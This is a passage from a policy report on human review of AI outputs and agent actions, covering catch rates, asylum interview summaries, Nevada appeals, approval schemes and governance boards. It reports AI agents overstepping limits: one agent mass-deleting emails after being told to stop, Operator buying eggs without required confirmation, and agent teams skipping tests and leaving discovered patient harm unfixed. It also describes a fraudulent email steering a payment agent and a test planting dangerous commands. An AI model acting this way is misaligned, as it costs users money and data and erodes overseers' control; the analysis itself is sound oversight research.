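Recchia and colleagues describe a later review by Vaccaro and colleagues that gives Green's first objection some support. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. That is becoming less common, except where the reviewer has information that the model lacks.

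But "cannot" is too strong as a general claim. The transcriptionists discussed earlier removed most of the errors in dictated notes, and Qazi's coloured lights seem to have helped physicians. Green's argument is strongest against policies that require a reviewer but no evidence that the reviewer catches errors, as many current policies do.

Green proposes *institutional oversight*. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. The housing agency would have to run its seeded-error test before buying the tool and publish the catch rate, even if it was low. The process would be slow, and a small agency might struggle to produce the evidence, but the work would fall to people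 who can still choose a different system.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned in May 2026 that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. In their view, firms should instead assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before using AI.

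Banks have said something similar. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that members of an advisory group suggested *wargaming*, simulated exercises that explore how a system might fail. Neither document sets official policy, and firms have an interest in rules that require fewer reviewers.

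The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, keeps a role for output review. It suggests that a person might approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. It also recommends rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions and investigating those who approve everything. The firm and its staff remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

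Accountability for the whole process depends on an outside body that can enforce it. A financial supervisor can demand a bank's records and fine the bank. A benefits agency may have no comparable supervisor, and its claimants cannot switch to another agency. Without the public approval Green proposes, or something similar, declaring the agency responsible could achieve as little as requiring a reviewer's signature.

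### Reasons to keep a person involved

Some arguments for human review do not depend on the catch rate. One is *contestability*, a person's ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. The claimant whose hours fell may know things that aren't in the file, and she needs to tell someone who can act on them. This is a strong argument for a hearing, but a weaker one for having a stranger approve the draft beforehand, since the stranger will usually not speak to her.

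Another argument is that being judged by a machine is degrading. European law has reflected this concern since at least 1978, when France's data protection law barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. Neither greater accuracy nor nominal review answers this objection. A reviewer who signs off after four seconds with the file misleads the claimant about how the agency treated her. Telling her that software made the decision would show her more respect.

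The argument from responsibility is that somebody must answer for a decision, and software cannot. Green could accept this and still object to making the reviewer that person. A reviewer with 30 files still to check that morning can only apologise for an error, whereas the official who approved the system can explain why the agency accepted a 5% error rate.

All three arguments support giving reviewers real decisions to make, even if they make fewer of them. An agency with limited staff could openly automate routine awards and use the hours it saves to talk to applicants before refusing them.

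### Appeals, audits and doing without AI

Appeals take less staff time than reviewing everything, because staff look only at the decisions that people challenge. People who appeal can also provide evidence that no earlier reviewer had. But appeals miss most errors. Suppose the housing agency stopped reviewing drafts, 20 of its 30 daily errors were wrongful refusals, and one in ten of those claimants appealed. Appeals would correct at most two errors a day. People who were overpaid would have no reason to appeal, and the agency might demand repayment years later.

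An agency can improve appeals by continuing existing payments until it has decided the appeal, and by giving the case to someone who starts from the file rather than the draft. Continuing payments reduces the harm of delay, but the agency will sometimes pay people who turn out not to qualify. Neither measure helps a claimant who believes the letter and doesn't appeal.

Audits do not depend on complaints. A 10% sample would include about three of the 30 errors each day, so within a few weeks the auditors would have dozens of errors to compare. They might notice that most involve an employer's letter, or that people with foreign documents get more wrongful refusals. If the agency then searches its records and reopens every similar case, an audit of a few files can help hundreds of people who would never learn of the errors if the agency only fixed the model.

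Doing without AI makes sense when review would have to be so thorough that the tool saves no time, or when nobody can show that the reviewed system works. It removes the model's errors but brings back those of caseworkers. With one reviewer per draft, the agency sends 23 wrong letters a day. Without the tool, it would send 18 if caseworkers got 3% of decisions wrong, and 48 if they got 8% wrong. At 3%, the agency should probably drop the tool, unless the longer wait did more harm.

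The tool may also add less than it seems to. In the freelancers' experiment, Recchia and colleagues had a separate group of ten people answer the questions using web searches but no AI. These ten averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two of them scored higher than anyone in the larger group. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held anyone back, but an agency with some excellent caseworkers might want to check whether AI answers would hold them back before making them reviewers.

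It should do so early, because going back gets harder with time. Liu and colleagues warn that doctors who rely on AI for a long time can lose diagnostic skills, and that trainees who use it too soon may never develop them. Benefits office staff could lose skills in the same way after a few years of editing drafts. Having a small, rotating group of them decide a random sample of cases from scratch would preserve some of that skill and give the office an up-to-date human error rate to compare with the tool's.

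## How does the speed of review affect its quality?

The housing agency would need at least 100 staff hours a day to review its 600 letters at Nevada's pace. Suppose it has only 30 hours (1,800 minutes), with five reviewers reading for six hours each, and that 30 of the day's drafts are wrong. The agency can give every draft three minutes, or it can give some drafts longer and send the rest out unread.

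### Three minutes for every draft, or nine for a third of them

The better choice depends on how the catch rate rises with time. Assume that a reviewer who spends *t* minutes on a wrong draft catches the error with probability

*C(t) = 0.9(1 − e^(−t/4))*

On this curve, the reviewer catches 47% of errors in three minutes, 70% in six and 81% in nine. The gains shrink because the reviewer finds the obvious errors in the first few minutes and needs longer for the others. The catch rate never passes 90%, because this reviewer would miss some errors however long they looked.

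| Use of the 1,800 minutes | Errors caught | Errors sent out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes on all 600 drafts | 14 | 16 |
| 9 minutes on 200 flagged drafts that contain 24 of the errors | 19 | 11 |
| 9 minutes on 200 drafts chosen at random | 8 | 22 |

Triage does best here because the flagged third of the drafts holds 80% of the errors. Reviewers catch about 1.7 times as large a share of the errors when they spend nine minutes on a draft instead of three. Reviewing only the flagged third is therefore worthwhile only if it holds more than 1/1.7, or about 59%, of all the errors.

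The agency could also split the time between flagged and unflagged drafts. With triage this good, that would catch almost no additional errors. But if the flagged drafts held only 18 of the 30 errors, each of the first two plans would catch a little over 14, while spending six minutes on each flagged draft and a minute and a half on each of the others would catch about 16. The less an agency trusts its triage, the more time it should leave for unflagged drafts.

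Triage also exposes fewer correct drafts to mistaken corrections. If reviewers introduce errors into 2% of the correct drafts they read, as assumed earlier, the agency sends 14 wrong letters a day with triage. If they instead spend three minutes on every draft, it sends 27, hardly better than the 30 it would send without review.

The six errors outside the flagged third still go out, and they may not be a random sample of the errors. A rule that flags complicated incomes would probably miss the claimant whose hours were cut, because her file is short, but a rule that flags uncited documents would catch her case.

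These results depend on the shape of the curve, which is invented. If a reviewer needed two minutes to open the file and understand the case, and only then started to find errors along the same curve, three minutes on every draft would catch six errors. Nine minutes on a third of the drafts would catch seven, even if that third were chosen at random.

An organisation can measure how review time affects its own reviewers' accuracy by seeding drafts with known errors. It would give reviewers different time limits, say two, four, eight and fifteen minutes, and count how many of the errors they catch at each. It has to assign the limits at random. Its ordinary review logs would be misleading because reviewers spend longer on difficult drafts, which could make slow reviews look worse than quick ones. With about 100 seeded errors at each limit, each measured catch rate would be accurate to within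 roughly ten percentage points. The test should also include correct drafts, to check whether hurried reviewers wrongly change more of them.

### How a backlog shortens reviews

A daily average hides the fact that work arrives unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, drafts reach one reviewer at random moments, the reviewer takes them in order, and review times vary randomly around an average *s*. Let *ρ* be the load, meaning the share of the reviewer's time that the incoming work requires. The average time from a draft's arrival to the end of its review is then

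*W = s / (1 − ρ)*

With ten-minute reviews, an average draft takes 50 minutes to get through at 80% load and three hours and twenty minutes at 95%, which is 5 and 20 times the length of the review itself. A reviewer at 95% load still has some idle minutes but can't save them for the next rush. Several reviewers sharing a queue would clear it faster at the same load, though their delays also climb steeply as the load nears 100%.

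A reviewer at 95% load can shorten the queue by reading faster. Cutting each review from ten minutes to eight lowers the load to 76% and the average time in the system from 200 minutes to 33. On the assumed curve, the catch rate falls from 83% to 78%. Everyone notices the shorter queue, but nobody knows about the additional errors that get through. If a manager then decides that the reviewer can take 25% more drafts, the load returns to 95%, and the reviewer is again under pressure to read faster, this time starting from eight minutes per review.

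The housing agency's three-minute plan leaves no spare time. If one of the five reviewers is off sick and the letters still have to go out, the others have 2.4 minutes per draft, and the number of errors they can be expected to catch falls from 14 to 12.

*An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023*, by ICIBI, the inspectorate that monitors the British interior ministry's border and asylum work, found that the ministry had sacrificed routine quality checks to clear its oldest claims. This offers some evidence of how backlog targets affect careful work, though officials were deciding these cases themselves rather than reviewing AI outputs.

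Tuckett (2026), the current chief inspector, found in *An inspection of asylum casework* that the pressure had continued. The number of people waiting for a first decision fell by 40% between the end of 2023 and October 2025. But in the last twelve months of that period, only 54% of decisions got a satisfactory quality score by the inspectors' count, or 62% by the ministry's, against a target of 75%. In one internal check of 47 decisions to grant asylum, 37 contained too little evidence to support a decision.

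Tuckett also describes how a time limit can leave a gap in the record. The ministry had told caseworkers to keep the main asylum interview to two hours, with a possible half-hour extension. In some files inspectors read, caseworkers had asked applicants to limit their answers and had not properly explored important facts. More than 80% of caseworkers who answered a survey said the interviews were too short. The ministry disputed parts of this account and said it had brought in a more flexible model in November 2024.

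Inexperience was also part of the problem. In 2023 the ministry had hired more than 800 caseworkers quickly, without testing them for the skills the job needs, and from April 2024 caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year. The inspection doesn't show how much of the problem was due to the targets and how much to inexperience. But a backlog tends to produce both, because an organisation that is behind rushes its hiring as well as its work.

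### Why attention fades when errors are rare

Even without a backlog, reviewers can speed up because the drafts are nearly always right. In the baggage-screening experiment described earlier, volunteers missed a far larger share of targets when targets were rare. One reason is that a vague doubt is less likely to be right when errors are rare, and people learn this from experience.

Suppose a reviewer has doubts about 60% of wrong drafts and 5% of right ones. If 5% of all drafts are wrong, 39% of those doubts will be about drafts with a real error. If the model improves and only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 11%. A reviewer who opens the file to check each doubt will then find nothing wrong about nine times out of ten. They will probably start to ignore the weaker doubts, including some about real errors.

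Skipping the check altogether can also appear to work. Someone who approves 20 drafts unread has a 36% chance of letting no errors through if 5% of drafts are wrong, and an 82% chance if 1% are wrong.

Triage counteracts this for the drafts it flags. In the agency's flagged third, 12% of drafts are wrong, so 62% of a reviewer's doubts are justified. The time model assumes the same curve for every draft. If attention does follow the error rate, the model understates the benefit of triage and overstates what a quick look at the other 400 drafts would achieve, since only 1.5% of those are wrong.

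### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals have the most data on whether AI drafts still save time once staff have to read them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the activity logs of 75 health care staff at a large New York City health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The AI generated a draft for every patient message, including the 80% that received no reply.

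Staff used the drafts 19.4% of the time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* suggests that this is the share of replies that began from a draft. If so, only about four in 100 drafts were used in a reply. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its instructions to the model.

The researchers, from New York University (NYU), found that drafts shortened turnaround by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds. But staff chose when to use a draft and may have chosen the easiest messages, so the drafts may not account for all of the time saved. The researchers also estimated that reading a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone. If a message takes 30 seconds to read, reading a draft and discarding it wastes about 40 seconds, as much time as using two drafts saves. A health system could avoid much of this waste by generating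 drafts only for messages that are likely to need a reply.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health, found that access to drafts was associated with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly all the drafts they used and that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. A board that relies on staff's impressions may therefore overestimate how much time a tool saves.

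Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a rural health system. The researchers compared physicians' replies with drafts from the health system's own tool and six other models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to estimate how much editing each draft would need. The drafts were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate details, or failed to ask the right follow-up question. For example, when a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux reported persistent nausea, the draft suggested a change of diet, while her physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

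The Dartmouth team developed a training method that cut the estimated editing by 26%, but it has not yet measured how long clinicians take over the improved drafts. Less editing can also mean that clinicians are missing errors. The nausea draft needed a new question, but a hurried physician could have sent it unchanged, as many did with wrong drafts in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, and that would have looked like a success in a log of edits.

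None of these studies shows how missed errors vary with review time, which is what the housing agency needs to know. The messaging studies recorded time or editing but didn't count missed errors, and Biro's team counted them but didn't vary the time. The messaging studies do suggest that an agency shouldn't count on a large time saving and, if one appears, should find out what reviewers have stopped doing.

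### What a random sample can do

An organisation with too many drafts to review may check only a random sample. This works well for measuring quality but badly for preventing harm. If the housing agency checked a random 10% of its letters before posting them, at least 27 of the 30 errors would still go out on an average day.

The same sample is very useful for measuring the error rate. Over 20 working days it would cover 1,200 letters, enough to estimate an error rate of 5% to within about 1.2 percentage points. That precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so 1,200 letters would give nearly the same precision for an agency that sends a million.

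To prevent harm, reviewers should read the drafts most likely to be wrong. The error rate they find there, 12% in the flagged third, is higher than the overall rate, so the agency has to sample at random to measure quality. It can sample drafts before review to measure how good the model is, or letters after review to measure the quality of what claimants receive.

The agency also needs to sample the 400 drafts that triage passes over. Thoroughly rechecking ten of those a day would give it a sample of 400 after 40 days. It would expect to find about six errors in that sample if triage was working as planned, and about 15 if triage was missing half of all errors.

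### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Caseworkers still make the decisions. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. Caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group. Reviewers who checked a sample of decisions found about the same quality in both groups.

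The pilot's result is hard to generalize because technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. The 23 minutes cover only the caseworkers' reading, not the specialists' checks. The finding on quality also applies only to summaries that had passed this check. The pilot was also small, and caseworkers logged their own times.

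The tool went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Most of the information about what has happened since then comes from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the ministry to suspend the tool. It draws on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. From April to July, the ministry's experts checked 203 summaries, which the group puts at 0.3% of the total.

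Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries (22%) failed the first check. The experts looked again at 56 that had failed or raised a concern, and 30 of those failed. The Open Rights Group counts these 30 as 15% of the sample and compares both percentages with the pilot's 9%, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

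The criticism that the experts checked only 0.3% of cases is the weaker one. That figure relies on an estimate of 70,000 cases, because the ministry has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, and a small share can still give a good measurement. If the experts chose the 203 cases at random, and the second check was more accurate than the first, the true failure rate is probably between 10% and 20%, which is precise enough to act on.

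However, the live rate and the pilot rate measure different things. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. Illingworth found that a live summary fails only if the experts judge it unhelpful for getting to know the case or give it a low score for consistency. The experts also score whether it left out the most important facts, but that score cannot make a summary fail. The live rate may therefore understate the errors that are hardest for a caseworker to notice.

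The larger problem is that reviewers now check only a sample of summaries. In the pilot, a specialist checked every summary before it reached a caseworker. Now caseworkers have to notice faults themselves, usually without help. The pilot version also gave no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source. Illingworth found that the ministry's inbox for reporting bad summaries had received seven reports in four months. If even 10% of summaries are faulty and caseworkers have used thousands of them, they are either missing most of the faults or not reporting them.

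The ministry's main answer is that caseworkers read the original evidence. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were saved on reading the transcript, so caseworkers save time only to the extent that they read the summary instead.

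Caseworkers who review a transcript faster after seeing a summary may be reading all of it or skimming, and the pilot's data don't show which. Some caseworkers said the summary refreshed their memory of a case, and a person who already knows the outline of a long transcript can read all of it faster. The ministry could test this by omitting an important fact in the transcript from some summaries and counting how many caseworkers still take it into account.

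The ministry's overall figures are also inconclusive. The Electronic Immigration Network reports the group's finding that monthly first decisions have fallen by about 42% since April 2026 compared with the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. Staffing and the mix of cases could explain both changes, so they aren't evidence that the tool slows people down. But they are a reason not to calculate the total time saved by multiplying 23 minutes by the number of cases.

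According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information as it plans next year's inspections, and the ministry has promised updated evaluations. Both the group and Illingworth say the model is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A current model might make fewer mistakes, but the ministry would need to run new tests to find out.

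### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's employment agency (DETR) promised a larger saving. It estimated that staff took an average of three hours to review a hearing and write a ruling, and that the AI tool would take five minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The agency's 2025 award entry, *Transforming Public Service*, listed a reduction in turnaround of up to 75% among the project's results. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent described the tool as still weeks from use, after disappointing accuracy had delayed it, and the agency had been testing it on old appeals. The 75% therefore can't describe results for live claims.

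The five-minute figure does not include human review. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes a critic who said the process would save time only if that review was very cursory. By the agency's figures, even with a half-hour review, the process would save a lot of time on a three-hour ruling, but the agency has not said what share of errors reviewers would catch in half an hour, so it has not shown that this is long enough.

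Nevada's referees have one advantage over the housing agency's reviewers, because under the existing process they conduct the hearings themselves. A referee who still does so under the new process will have heard the claimant explain why she left her job, and may notice if the draft omits her explanation. The referee is most likely to notice if the draft arrives soon after the hearing, so a fast tool could improve the review. Referees would be less likely to notice omissions if the agency used the time saved to give each of them many more hearings, because they would begin to confuse the cases.

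The 90% success rate in the agency's contract also depends on reviewers. According to The Nevada Independent, it means that state workers judge nine out of ten decisions correct. If those workers missed 30% of the errors, a tool that was wrong 14% of the time would appear to pass. Testing on old appeals should reduce this risk, since staff can compare each draft with the ruling a referee wrote at the time.

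The tool has since gone into use, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll. He predicts that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will come to be seen as the bottleneck in a process built for speed. The agency does not appear to have published any figures on live appeals that could test this. The most useful figures would be how often each referee changes a draft, how long the reviews take, and whether either number falls over time.

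Somebody would also have to check those figures often. Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits* reported that a governance committee would meet to monitor the model for invented information and bias, weekly while the agency adjusted it and quarterly once it was live. If the tool starts to skip a certain kind of document the day after a quarterly meeting, the committee may not discuss the problem for three months. Until then, the referees and claimants are the people most likely to notice.

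## When should a person approve an AI agent's actions?

A Nevada referee checks one finished ruling per case, but an agent may not produce a single finished output to check. One request can lead to hundreds of steps, and some of them take effect before anyone sees a result.

Suppose the housing agency gives an agent access to its email, web browser and payment system. An office manager asks it to book a colleague's trip to a conference and pay the week's 12 supplier invoices, which together take 166 steps. If the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 15% chance of making at least one mistake. Opening the wrong fare page would be harmless, but buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day would lose the agency money.

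Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look fine. Suppose an email arrives in a supplier's name with new bank details. The agent reads it, updates the supplier's record and pays the usual monthly bill. Reading email is routine, anyone can change the record back, and the amount is correct. But if a fraudster wrote the email, the agency's payment goes to the fraudster.

### Four ways to approve one request

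The manager could approve every step, or approve a plan at the start and let the agent carry it out. The agency could instead set limits in advance. For example, the agent may spend up to $500 at a time and $7,000 a week, may email only colleagues, and may not change a supplier's bank details. It has to ask before exceeding these limits. A fourth option is for the agent to stop only before actions that nobody can undo.

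| What the agent does | Every step | Plan | Limits | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes a plan | – | 1 stop | – | – |
| Reads emails and invoices, compares fares | 150 stops | – | – | – |
| Reserves a hotel room with free cancellation, $180 | 1 stop | – | – | – |
| Buys a non-refundable plane ticket, $640 | 1 stop | – | 1 stop | 1 stop |
| Emails the itinerary to the conference organiser | 1 stop | – | 1 stop | 1 stop |
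| Changes a supplier's bank details | 1 stop | – | 1 stop | – |
| Pays 12 invoices of $400 each | 12 stops | – | – | 12 stops |
| **Total** | **166** | **1** | **3** | **14** |

At 20 seconds each, approving every step takes 55 minutes. The manager might be able to book the trip and pay the bills in that time without an agent. The dangerous request is also number 154, after more than 150 that were probably fine.

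Approving the plan takes a minute and would catch a misunderstanding, such as the wrong city. But the manager approves it before the agent has opened the supplier's email, so the plan can't include the new bank details. The agency could tell the agent to check with the manager whenever it departs from the plan, though the agent might well consider updating a record part of paying the bill.

An agent that asks for approval only before irreversible actions may ask at the wrong point. For example, it might change a supplier's bank details without asking, because the change is reversible, and then ask to pay that supplier $400. The manager knows the supplier and sees no reason to refuse. A reversible step can do permanent harm if a later, irreversible one relies on it, so the payment request should at least show that the account number is new and where it came from.

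The limits catch the change of bank details. They also cap the damage even if no one is watching, since the agent cannot spend more than $7,000 a week without a person's approval. But they don't stop the agent from paying the same $400 invoice twice. The agency could keep the limits and add one approval for the whole batch of payments, shown as a list with duplicates and changed details marked. The manager would then make four decisions instead of 166.

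### What users do with permission requests

The most detailed figures on how people handle approval requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. With manual approval, it asks before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Many experienced users stop approving individual steps and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something looks wrong. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which summarises an earlier Anthropic study, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, up from 5%, according to a summary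 of the study on the website jc-aiwiki.

This may reflect growing trust, but people who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study as reposted by The Greek Courier, also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may simply have been adjusting the product to their preferences.

Interrupting an agent while it works suits programming, where people can usually restore an earlier version, better than payments, where the money may be gone before anyone notices. It also works only if the agent stops when told. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, mentions a Meta employee whose agent mass-deleted her emails even though she had told it to stop.

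An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent run freely on his own code, often in three or four sessions at once, but switches back to approving each item when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him.

### Habit or good proposals?

A 97% approval rate could mean that users approve requests without reading them, or that nearly all the requests deserve approval. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 970. Someone who rejects 3% at random also approves about 970, but stops only about one of the bad requests.

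A change in the approval rate is hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber gives an earlier figure of 93%, and the rise since then could mean that Claude makes better proposals or that users read fewer of them. Users do push back on some things, since they reject 39% of plans. But people have preferences about plans, and they have little reason to object to a request to run a routine test.

Planting dangerous commands among an agent's permission requests can show how well human approval works. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). *Auto mode*, an automated check meant to allow safe actions and block risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands.

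Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Attention fades when bad requests are rare, as it did in the baggage-screening experiments. Some of the drop may also be because people who click quickly see more requests, so they make up a larger share of the testers who reach 50.

Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have helped very little. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of them (5%). Together they would have caught just under 90% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for auto mode alone. The testers stopped a larger share (15%) of the commands that auto mode caught, so the two checks seem to tend to miss some of the same commands.

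These results are strong evidence that people approve commands out of habit, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts less. Its article omits how often auto mode blocks safe commands, so readers cannot weigh the catch rate against the safe commands it blocks.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may keep manual approval for riskier work, which could explain part of the difference. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, but still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

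An organisation can run the same kind of test on its own queue. It can also check what happened after approval, such as how many payments someone later had to recover. Response times are useful if the organisation separates them by risk. A manager who spends three seconds reviewing a request to open a web page and three seconds reviewing one to pay a new supplier is probably not reading either.

### Singapore's checkpoints

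Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026 and expanded it in May. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and wherever users ask for it. It counts payments and sent messages as irreversible, which gives the 14 stops in the table. The change to the bank details would probably be a fifteenth, because the framework lists editing sensitive data as a high-stakes action.

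IMDA prefers to enforce these checkpoints in software, since an agent may ignore or lose track of a written instruction. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator, an early browsing agent, bought a journalist some eggs without asking for the required confirmation, the NZ Herald reported. OpenAI said Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. A payment system that rejects unapproved payments would block such a purchase even if the agent failed to ask. IMDA also suggests refusing an action by default when the approver cannot be reached.

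Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written reason for both approvals and rejections, so that rejecting an action doesn't take more paperwork than approving it. IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, since a low override rate may signal rubber-stamping.

In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review is practical. An AI agent handles 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

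This triage is sensible, but Dayos treats every action in the first group as reversible, including requests for access. If the company gives access to the wrong person and later withdraws it, that person still knows what they read, so two weeks is a long time to wait for an audit.

Under IMDA's framework, the organisation and the people who oversee an agent remain accountable for its actions. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they can reach, and product teams build, test and monitor them. Security teams set the basic protections, and users follow the rules and report problems. If the housing agency pays the fraudster because nobody had set a rule about bank details, the leaders and the product team are mainly at fault. The manager shares the blame if the request they approved clearly marked the account as new.

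### What OpenAI's dots have to ask

OpenAI's *dots*, personal agents launched in September 2026, combine several of these schemes. A dot works in the apps its user connects and can look for ways to help without being asked. During this background research, it has read-only tools (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. Users define what a dot may do on its own and can set Custom Rules. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts.

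Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, always require the user's approval. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises that every purchase will go through a security check and that the agent won't receive the actual card details. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and confirms with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026).

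Shoppers can judge an agent's actions more easily than Anthropic's testers can, because they know what they wanted and a price is easier to read than a line of code. A fingerprint scan helps show who approved the purchase, but people can scan a finger without reading the total.

Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Ortiz (2026) writes in *Dots opens up* that the company extended Wallet to the cheaper Plus plan in the US on 2 December. If OpenAI later considers dropping some approvals, the share of purchases that users return or dispute would be better evidence than the share they approve.

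### When several agents share the work

Organisations can also divide a job among several agents, which makes it less clear who should check the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose between these goals, because the researchers designed the task so that meeting the cost target would mean missing at least half of the cases.

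The teams put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, so a model's gap on one task was a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

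Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete sepsis software and less likely to discover that it harmed patients. When they did discover the harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Differences in these behaviours accounted for 84% of the safety gap on the sepsis task and a smaller share on the news task.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Making one agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it, helped with most models on the sepsis task. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the managing agent.

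The safety lead was itself an agent, so the experiment does not show that naming a person would work as well. But human approval can fail in a similar way. Suppose one of the housing agency's agents maintains supplier records and another pays the bills. A clerk approves a change to a supplier's bank details because the email requesting it looks genuine, and a manager approves the payment because it matches the record. Neither phones the supplier. The agency should give one person responsibility for the whole process, from the email to the payment, and the authority to stop it.

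## Who sits on a governance board, and what can it decide?

Supplier records and payments usually belong to different departments, so only someone senior can put one person in charge of the whole payment process. The housing agency's governance board could do that, or it could bar AI agents from handling payments. Its power to do either depends on who its members are and whether its decisions are binding.

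### The US federal model

M-25-21, the White House memorandum on federal AI use, requires about two dozen large agencies to have an AI governance board. The Biden administration created these boards, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the Trump administration kept them. Each agency's second-in-command, a deputy secretary or equivalent, chairs its board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. Other members must cover IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. "When relevant", the board must also include people from, for example, procurement, customer experience and the office that will use the AI.

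A deputy secretary can make departments cooperate, which a committee of specialists often can't, but someone who helps run a whole department has little time to read a long impact assessment.

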